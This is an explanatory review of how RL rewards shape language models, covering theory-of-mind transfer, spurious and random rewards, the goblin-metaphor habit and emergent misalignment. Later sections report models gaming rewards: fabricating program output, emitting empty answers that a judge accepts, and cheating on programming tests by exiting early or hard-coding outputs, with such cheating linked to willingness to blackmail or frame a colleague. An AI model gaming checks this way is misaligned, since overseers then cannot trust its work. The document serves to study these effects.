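*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions, none above third order. The model's score rose from 28.8% to 82.8% on fourth-order questions and from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi, a separate dataset. Its scores on mathematics problems did not change, but *MARO* (2026), which trains models in simulated social interactions, reports gains in mathematics as well.

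Some results suggest that the models did not learn to reason about beliefs in the intended way. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 85.8% on the fourth-order questions, compared with GPT-4o's 46.2%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly doubled its accuracy on Hi-ToM, a set of such questions, while cutting its response length by 88%. Models trained to imitate the correct answers, without writing out any reasoning, did about as well as the RL-trained ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that patterns in the stories may be enough to answer the questions.

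Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested this more directly. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on every combination of three datasets. Accuracy rose sharply on the datasets used in training, for example from 27% to over 90% on FANToM, which asks about conversations that people join and leave. On OpenToM, which no copy had seen in training, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. The trained models also did no better when FANToM questions about the same kind of conversation asked for a list of people instead of a choice between two answers.

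Sarangi and Salam also found large gains on fourth-order questions, but drew a different conclusion. A model trained on the first three orders was right on 73% of first-order questions and 94% of fourth-order ones. If it were tracking beliefs, the extra layers should have made the questions harder, as they did for the untrained model. A program had generated the stories from templates, and Sarangi and Salam think the model learned a pattern that works better on longer chains of beliefs. Training a model only on fourth-order questions lowered its accuracy on first-order questions from 66% to 35%, which supports this explanation.

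The fourth-order gains in the earlier study involved the same kind of template, so they are weak evidence of a general skill. The gain on ToMi is better evidence, but most of ToMi's stories are also about objects that someone moves while another person is away.

A high score on new questions from a dataset used in training doesn't show that a model has learned a general skill, either. Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained models on four datasets, including OpenToM, and tested them on other questions from the same four. Average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 67.0% with ordinary GRPO and to 74.2% when the model first had to write an if-then rule about what the person would do. Training on the correct answers by imitation gave 66.7%. On OpenToM, the 7-billion-parameter model improved by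 more than 35 points. Sarangi and Salam had found no improvement on OpenToM after training on other datasets. The two studies used different OpenToM questions, but the contrast suggests that much of the gain depends on having seen the dataset. Oh and colleagues also point out that their reward checks the answer and the format but not whether the rule is correct.

The best evidence that gains can carry over comes from Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*. They trained newer models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, on 700 difficult questions that experts wrote to defeat shortcuts. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and on the quality and length of the reasoning. They then tested the models on six other benchmarks, including SimpleToM, which asks what a person will do as well as what they know, and Social IQa, the source of the prompts in the running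 example.

| Study | Test not used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| Sarangi and Salam | OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM with list answers | 43.0% | 40.9–45.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | SimpleToM | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Social IQa | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The figures are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also improved on the other four new benchmarks. A version trained without the rewards for reasoning and length achieved about four fifths of the overall gain, so those rewards can't be the main reason this training carried over to new benchmarks and Sarangi and Salam's did not. The harder questions or the newer model could explain the difference, but no experiment has separated their effects.

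Accuracy on Social IQa hardly changed, even though the reward scored social reasoning. It had only a little room to improve, since OpenAI's o3 got 82.9% and the official answers are not always the most plausible ones. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of the mismatch for a developer who trains on Social IQa prompts with a toxicity reward. If accuracy stays at 77%, the toxicity reward may have failed to teach social reasoning, but a well-matched reward might have produced the same score.

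## Which behaviour is reinforced when the reward does not score the task?

Training on a toxicity reward can change a model's answers to Social IQa questions a great deal without changing its accuracy. Training reinforces whatever the higher-scoring responses to a prompt have in common. A shared property such as brevity is a proxy feature if it raises the reward but isn't what the reward is meant to measure. Researchers have planted proxy features in rewards to see which ones a policy learns and how much damage they do. They have also trained models on random rewards, which favour no feature, and some of those models still became much better or worse at mathematics.

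### Candidates in the running example

Suppose Robin laughs at Jesse's drawing in front of the whole class, and the question is how Jesse will feel. "Humiliated, and furious with Robin for being so cruel" is a good answer. But words like "furious" and "cruel" are common in angry comments, so a toxicity classifier may score this answer slightly worse than a blander one. The policy could make its answers blander in several ways.

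| Change | Example | Why it might score better | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | "Hurt." | Fewer words that could raise the toxicity score | Still right, with less detail |
| Vaguer | "Jesse will have feelings about it." | No strong words | Almost empty |
| More agreeable | "Jesse will see that Robin meant well." | Warm wording | Probably wrong |
| Evasive | "It depends on what Jesse is like." | No judgement of anybody | No answer |

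These are hypotheses. Without a controlled run, nobody knows which behaviour a toxicity reward would favour, and the result may differ between classifiers. The harm would also depend on which behaviour is reinforced. A policy that gives shorter answers may still answer the question about Jesse as accurately as before, while one that always says "it depends" no longer answers it.

### Features that are easy to detect

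*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether RL favours features that a model can easily detect. The researchers used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The policy had to write positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10. The training prompts with such a rating also had the word "review" in front of it, and the others did not. The policy could therefore earn the full reward by relying on either the rating or the word. The researchers then tested it on prompts that had only one of the two.

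Extractability here means how quickly a classifier based on the model learned to recognise a feature. Policies tended to rely on whichever feature was more extractable. Adding training prompts that had the misleading feature without the target feature reduced this tendency. The policy needed no such prompts when the target feature was very easy to detect, but in three harder tasks they had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training set. In the hardest task, a policy trained on many of these prompts also began to write negative text when the target feature was present.

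The study covers only small models and one misleading feature at a time, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to reach a high reward on ordinary prompts. The misleading features are also properties of the prompt, unlike brevity and vagueness, which are properties of the response. The results are therefore more relevant to when a policy changes its behaviour than to which behaviour it adopts. In the running example, a policy might learn to answer blandly whenever a question mentions a quarrel, because detecting a quarrel is easier than judging whether a frank answer would offend anyone.

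### Rewarding a single word

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The normal reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The altered versions also gave a reward of 1 to some wrong answers based on a feature of the response itself, such as the presence of a particular word. After 500 training steps, the researchers tested each policy on 500 new problems and counted only the right answers.

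| Answers with a reward of 1 | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Right answers only | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also a random half of the wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did little harm because the policy could not learn to cause them. It could learn to write "Certainly" or "python", and the rest of its answer changed too. With "Certainly", it opened with a cheerful sentence and then did mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output because it could not run it.

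When almost every answer earns the reward, the advantages are zero and learning stops. By then, the policy had learned a good deal of arithmetic with "Certainly", but with "python" it had swapped its arithmetic for a method that did not work. Repeated runs and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

To find out what makes a trigger harmful, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 3 once with each of 51 three-word phrases. Before training, they measured how often each phrase appeared and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers containing the phrase under the correct reward. It is positive if those answers are right more often than other answers to the same problems. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes.

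| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |

"Reason step by" is part of the prompt's instructions, and the policy ended up repeating them instead of answering. "Let me verify" was similarly associated with wrong answers but was rarer. The reward for right answers eliminated it before it could spread, so it did almost no harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the right answers, even when they were rare at first. Accuracy then levelled off early because wrong answers containing such a phrase received as much reward as right ones.

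In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) summarise this result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the phrase's initial frequency. Because true advantages average zero for each problem, this product equals the covariance between containing the phrase and being right, with correctness measured on GRPO's normalised scale. By the covariance rule, it gives the direction in which a reward for the phrase alone would initially move accuracy.

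Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors, and their product does not predict the results in the four examples. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify", so the second phrase should have done about half as much harm as the first. Instead, its policy ended up the most accurate of the four.

The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger earns the reward. When only half of the wrong answers containing "python" earned it, the policy did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with the correct reward. When 80% did, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model started to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

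Gupta and Joshi attribute the harmless result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. That cannot be the reason, because the conditional advantage depends on the correct reward and stays the same however often the faulty one is given. Average rewards explain the result better. Made-up program output is almost never right, so it earns about 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5 on average in the three versions. A Qwen policy that does the arithmetic can earn about 0.86, so made-up output earns more only when the trigger is fully reliable.

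Other triggers failed because the policy could not easily produce them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty reward had no effect on it. A reward for answers within a set length range was also hard to exploit. In most of these runs, fewer than 30% of wrong answers fell in the range, though about half did for some wide ranges. A general preference for shorter answers may be easier to learn, since the policy does not have to hit a particular length.

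A reward's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the result. Rewards that accepted only wrong answers that were slightly too high, or only those slightly too low, led to lower accuracy than a reward that accepted both, even though they accepted fewer wrong answers. The one-sided errors probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. In runs that had levelled off, using the correct reward at every tenth step repaired most of the damage. Preventing a collapse required the correct reward at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger in most cases.

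### Proxy features that nobody planted

Policies also find proxy features on their own. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model judged the answers and tended to accept any that opened like reasoning. Eventually 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A reward for low toxicity would probably also give empty answers a very high score.

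Less extreme cases are harder to notice. In a study of reward models that score each step of a solution, 43% of the policy's gain in reward came from wording and vanished when the researchers rephrased its responses. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less connected to the task took longer to exploit, so a short training run may end before the problem appears.

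Some errors in a reward never teach the model a habit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that accept some wrong programs because of naturally occurring errors, not planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests from MBPP, a set of short programming problems, raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The errors did not become more common over 800 steps. Each was tied to a particular problem, so no single habit could exploit them all. A classifier's preference for bland wording would be more dangerous, because bland wording could raise the score on every social question.

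### Random rewards and mathematics scores

A spurious reward carries no correct information about the task, and the simplest example is a coin flip. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several such rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on their test set, MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems.

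| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards brought little or no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and some models got worse. Even Qwen improved much less on AIME 2025, a competition exam written after the models' training data was collected. The rewards other than the correct one changed its score on that exam by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

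Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code with an invented output. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%. If all answers had used code and 61% had been right, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the actual gain. Making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without this training, raised accuracy by 15 points.

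Shao and colleagues also rewarded the word "python" directly, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at mathematics. Rewarding the same word had ruined the arithmetic of the models in the other study. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often predict a program's output correctly, whereas the other policies made it up. A version of OLMo 2 used code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Whether rewarding a proxy feature helps or harms therefore depends on the model and the prompts as well as the feature.

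### Why a coin flip can help

More code can account for part of the improvement, but a random reward does not favour code. Each response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why they do not: clipping, memorised answers and model strength.

PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far each update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update stops pushing a word with a probability of 0.9 down once it reaches 0.72. Clipping does not limit that word's rise, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. A word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates then no longer cancel out, and the policy drifts towards what it already tended to write, which for Qwen included code. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism open,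 but in the February 2026 revision Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation. In their experiments, runs without clipping did not reproduce the gain over 650 steps, but results varied widely and some runs improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with the same model and training problems. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping took effect in at most 0.2% of cases. They also calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares only sizes, and a small push that always points the same way can build up over many steps while a large random one mostly averages out.

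A different explanation is that the model had memorised the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published later, Qwen's completion rate was zero, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 during its original training.

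The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They also found that Qwen's initial MATH-500 score was artificially low because it was unfamiliar with the chat format used in the test. Much of the apparent learning was adaptation to that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

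Memorisation does not explain every result. Chen and colleagues saw a Llama model rise from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training broke down. They note that the model it was built from and the model that supplied its training examples had both seen some of MATH-500, so memorisation may have contributed. But a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the problems did not improve in the same way, so familiarity with the test is not enough to explain the gain.

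Their own explanation is that strong models benefit because most of their responses are right, so a random reward has fewer wrong ones to reinforce. Consistent with this, when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its performance fluctuated without improving, while two stronger models improved early in training on the same problems.

The researchers conclude more than the mathematics behind this explanation supports. If 12 of 16 responses are right, a correct reward gives those 12 a total of 3 after GRPO subtracts the group average (before normalisation). Under the researchers' formula, a random reward reduces this total to zero on average, and the average is zero however many responses are right. The random fluctuations around that average are largest when half the responses are right. Strong models should therefore have steadier training, as the experiments show,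 but the formula does not explain why they would improve.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of response quality directly. They took two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more carefully chosen data had begun. They saved a set of responses from each version, assigned the responses random rewards, and trained each version on each set. They tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems, on which the earlier version scored 2.5% before RL and the later one 13.5%.

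| Source of responses | Version trained | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both versions learned from the same responses with the same rewards, so the number of right answers among those responses cannot explain why the later version gained more. Memorised test answers cannot explain it either, because the problems were new. The average gains were much smaller than those of the best runs, which may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw no comparable gain in OLMo 2, although they also used a different test and other versions of the model.

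A second experiment shows that the prompts can matter even when the reward is random. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every measurement. The instruction presumably led the model to produce the kind of response the test required, and some random updates reinforced it.

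This is the most direct evidence that prompts can improve a skill the reward does not score. Mao and colleagues describe the cause as reachability, or how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. Reachability is useful to measure, but it does not explain which updates improve the model or why they outweigh the harmful ones. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Memorisation and an unfamiliar format probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they cannot explain OLMo 2's gain on new problems.

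### Broad and narrow prompts

Clay and colleagues tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the range of prompts. In the OLMo 3 runs mentioned earlier, 10,000 mixed prompts damaged every skill they tested, while 100 mathematics prompts damaged mainly mathematics. On the mixed prompts, the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, rose sharply at around step 400, as the scores collapsed. In the same run, the model's earlier answers became less probable in mathematics, programming and instruction following, by about the same amount for prompts it had trained on and prompts it had not. On the mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly, so the model's probability became more concentrated while more of its answers were wrong.

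Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded differently. It got better at mathematics when trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, as in the earlier work. When trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

Clay and colleagues attribute the results to the responses the model commonly gives to each prompt set. On a narrow set, chance rewards reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, which helps if those answers are right. On a broad set, chance rewards reinforce so many different responses that the model stops favouring any of them. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. OLMo 3 gets 86% of GSM8K right, so it should benefit from becoming more certain of its answers, unless it was much weaker on the 100 problems it trained on.

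The narrow set was also far smaller, so the model saw each prompt more often. Clay and colleagues attribute the model's shift towards its usual answers to this repetition. If they are right, a large set of mathematics prompts might not have the same effect as a small one, and 100 mixed prompts might do less general damage than 10,000. Training on a large mathematics set and a small mixed set would separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition. Shao and colleagues saw Qwen improve when trained on the much larger collection of problems from which the 100 prompts came, which suggests that heavy repetition isn't necessary for a gain, at least in Qwen.

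The results still suggest that the damage in the running example could fall mostly on answers to social questions if random errors dominate the reward on those questions. A developer who checked only general knowledge and instruction following could miss it.

### How much of this applies to a toxicity reward

A toxicity reward depends on the response, so it is not random, but it does not measure correctness. On prompts that provoke real insults, it gives polite responses higher scores, and the policy should mostly learn to be polite. On harmless social questions, the differences in score come mainly from the classifier's small biases and errors. Group normalisation enlarges these differences.

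A random reward gives a new number every time, whereas a classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so its errors repeat. If it happens to give the answer "Hurt." a high score, it will do so whenever the policy writes that answer. Errors tied to the exact wording of a long answer may still act much like random ones, because the policy seldom writes the same long answer twice. But short answers recur, and so do habits such as vagueness. The experiments with planted words are therefore a closer guide to the effects of these errors than those with random rewards.

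They may even be too reassuring, because their rewards still favoured right answers. This eliminated "let me verify", and it probably also kept the policy from exploiting "python" when the word worked only half the time. A pure toxicity reward does not score accuracy. If vague answers score slightly better on half the social questions and no worse on the rest, they earn a higher average reward. Only a KL penalty, or higher classifier scores for some competing kind of answer, would then stop them from spreading.

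Training is also less likely to stall with a continuous toxicity score. In the arithmetic runs, the rewards became identical once every answer contained the trigger. Toxicity scores would still differ slightly between four vague answers, so GRPO could keep pushing the policy toward vaguer answers.

A policy may also avoid a penalty in unexpected ways. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo 3 kept writing in English but repeated words until the language detector no longer recognised the text as English. Both models still learned arithmetic, because correct answers that got past the detector earned a reward. A toxicity penalty provides no similar reward for better social reasoning.

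The two measurements from the phrase experiment can still help a developer judge the candidates in the running example: how often the policy already gives short, vague, agreeable or evasive answers, and whether they are right more or less often than other answers to the same question. Short answers are probably common already and may be no less accurate, so they could spread early and do little harm. Evasive answers would do more harm, but a policy that never gives them cannot learn them from this reward. A cautious chat model that already says "it depends" to one social question in ten would be at greater risk of learning them.

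Given the random-reward results, a rise in Social IQa accuracy after training with a toxicity reward would not show that the reward taught the model anything about people. The model may have adapted to the format of the questions, or recalled answers from the dataset, which has been public since 2019. None of the random-reward experiments described here used social questions, so we cannot use them to predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

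## Does what is learned spread to other prompts?

If a toxicity reward makes a model's answers to social questions vaguer, its answers to legal and medical questions may become vaguer too, even though training included no such questions. In some experiments, a habit learned on a narrow set of prompts spread almost fully to other prompts, while in other experiments it appeared mainly on prompts that resembled the training prompts.

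### How an update on one prompt reaches another

A training step moves the parameters in the direction that makes a response more probable, by an amount proportional to the response's advantage. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) writes out this update for a group of responses. For a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with advantage $A$, it is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

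where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Now take a response $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$. It has a gradient of its own, and for a small step its log-probability changes by approximately the inner product of that gradient with the step:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\;\approx\;\eta\,A\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x'),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big\rangle$$

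The inner product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive if the changes that make $y$ more likely mostly make $y'$ more likely too, negative if they mostly make $y'$ less likely, and zero if the two responses depend on different parameters.

A toy policy that gives either a vague or a specific answer shows how this works. The probability of a vague answer is $\sigma(a+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability. All prompts share the parameter $a$, while social and legal questions each have their own $b$. All parameters start at zero, so half of the answers are vague. With $\eta=0.1$ and an advantage of 1, one update on a vague answer to a social question raises that answer's log-probability by 0.05. It also raises the log-probability of a vague answer to a legal question by 0.025, but only because both kinds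 of question share $a$. If training on social questions continues until 98% of their answers are vague, $a$ and the social $b$ will each be about 2, and 88% of answers to legal questions will be vague too.

Nobody can tell by looking at two prompts how much they share in a model with billions of parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland that splits the inner product into factors. One factor depends on the training response and determines which words gain or lose probability. Another, the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a change in the model's raw scores on one prompt carries over to another prompt. The kernel doesn't depend on the reward, but it roughly determines which other prompts are affected by what the policy learns from the reward.

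The advantages in a group of responses to the same prompt add up to zero, so anything the responses' gradients share cancels. If all four answers to the question about Alex and the spilled food mention the kitchen floor, training on them gives the model no general push towards mentioning floors. Only the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers can spread. GRPO gives nearly tied answers large advantages, which makes any spread from them larger.

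The formula describes one small step. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives it for models that handle images and text, and proves that, to first order, any two examples influence each other equally. It also cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. But *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that analyses of single updates miss how changes accumulate over an RL run. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the approach to GRPO, points out that RL is harder to analyse than supervised training partly because the policy writes new training responses at every step, so each update changes the data for the next one.

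### What theory guarantees on new prompts

The first-order formula says nothing about whether the policy will do well on prompts it has not seen. For that, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a coverage condition. Let $d_0(x)$ be a prompt's share of the training prompts and $d_1(x)$ its share of the new ones. The condition is that the largest ratio between them is finite:

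$$C=\sup_x\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}<\infty$$

Let $g(x)$ be the policy's shortfall on a prompt, meaning the best possible expected reward minus the expected reward that the policy gets. A shortfall is never negative, so

$$\sum_x d_1(x)\,g(x)=\sum_x d_0(x)\,\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}\,g(x)\;\le\;C\sum_x d_0(x)\,g(x)$$

The average shortfall on the new prompts is at most $C$ times the average on the training prompts. Liu and colleagues propose a method that learns from $N$ human comparisons, and its bound on the average shortfall on new prompts is proportional to $C/\sqrt{N}$. If legal questions make up 1% of the training prompts and half of the new ones, $C$ is 50, and the developer needs about 2,500 times as many comparisons to get the guarantee they would have without the shift.

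If the training set contains no legal questions, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The policy may still do well on them, because the proof does not account for any similarity between legal questions and the training prompts. Liu and colleagues argue that the condition approximately holds for two chat benchmarks, because the benchmark prompts overlap with the training prompts on a two-dimensional plot. But the plot reduces representations with 1,536 dimensions to two, so prompts that look close on it can be far apart in the full representations.

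Even when the condition holds, it covers only the quality the reward is meant to measure, so answers to legal questions could stay non-toxic but become vague or wrong.

### The goblin metaphors

The best-documented case of unintended spread in a commercial model is a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often, usually as metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

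Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and most of them came from one personality setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which added a prompt telling the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

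OpenAI then compared responses in its RL training data that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A policy learns from such differences between responses to the same task. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of creatures, which were a proxy for playful writing.

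The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For a rare word, an equal proportional rise means a roughly equal change in log-probability, which is the quantity in the first-order formula. By that measure, the behavior carried over almost fully. The absolute increase was much smaller without the prompt because creatures were initially far rarer there. For example, a tenfold rise could take a word from 1% of responses to 10%, or from 0.01% to 0.1%.

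Later training gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised training, and OpenAI found many goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. A model trained to imitate such examples learns the habit directly on the prompts they contain, so the habit can spread without carrying over from one prompt to another. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but even without it, the model mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

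The comparison with and without the Nerdy prompt is good evidence of transfer during RL. It would be stronger with a second run that left out the Nerdy reward, since some other reward might also have favoured creatures. It isn't clear which route caused the later rise in GPT-5.5, because that model began training before OpenAI had found the cause. The fall in mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 is also hard to interpret, because Nerdy responses contained two thirds of the goblins and retiring them would have caused a large fall even if the model had not changed. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in its programming tool Codex, it had to add an instruction against using them.

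In the running example, a habit such as vagueness could spread from social questions to others during RL, and a developer who reused the policy's answers as training examples would pass it on to the next model. Vague answers are also much harder to search for than answers containing the word "goblin".

### Rewards for bad advice

Changes more serious than a stray metaphor can also spread. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. Researchers first found this in supervised training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL can also cause it.

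Each run trained either o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, or a version of it without safety training, on about 6,000 prompts from a single area: programming, health, legal questions or car maintenance. Another language model graded the responses. In half of the runs, it gave higher rewards to less accurate advice or less secure code. In the control runs, it gave higher rewards to more accurate advice or more secure code.

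The researchers then asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both starting models scored 0%. Most of the models rewarded for bad responses became more misaligned as training went on, and the effect was larger without safety training. The control models never became misaligned. Each pair of runs used prompts from the same area, so the change must have depended on which responses earned the reward, not on the prompts alone.

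One training run on bad health advice collapsed and never reached a high reward, and that model did not become misaligned. The model never properly learned the bad behaviour, so this run is not evidence that such behaviour can be learned without spreading to other prompts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many kinds of character from their original training text, including malicious ones. Training can make bad medical advice more probable by making a malicious character more active, which also affects other answers. In the first-order formula, this would mean that bad medical advice and malicious answers have similar gradients. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad examples. Those models learned by imitation,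 so the evidence for the same mechanism in RL is less direct. It consists mainly of the RL-trained models' written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" or another alternative persona.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar spread when the reward was easy to cheat. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by exiting before they ran or by hard-coding the expected output. The trained models cheated almost every time, and they were also more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in scenarios unrelated to programming. This willingness did not increase in models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed, or in models that happened not to discover the cheats.

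None of these rewards resembles a toxicity score. A reward for politeness is unlikely to make a malicious character more active, and might make it less active. But it could strengthen a different character, such as an evasive assistant who avoids saying anything that might offend, though nobody has tested this.

### General preferences, measured on five qualities

The researchers in the previous experiments chose rewards they expected to do harm, but Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, studied an ordinary case. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, then went through either PPO or Direct Preference Optimization. They measured five qualities that the comparisons did not score separately.

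| Quality | What the test measured | Average change | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxicity of continuations of toxic text | Negligible | None |
| Stereotyping | How often the model agreed with a stereotype | Up 150% | Imitation |
| Ethics | How often it failed to call a wrong act wrong | Down 31% | Both |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | Imitation |
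| Privacy | How often it revealed private information | Up 12% | PPO or Direct Preference Optimization |

The last column matters because imitation caused most of the harm to truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping. Someone who compared the models only before and after the whole procedure would wrongly attribute both effects to learning from rewards or comparisons.

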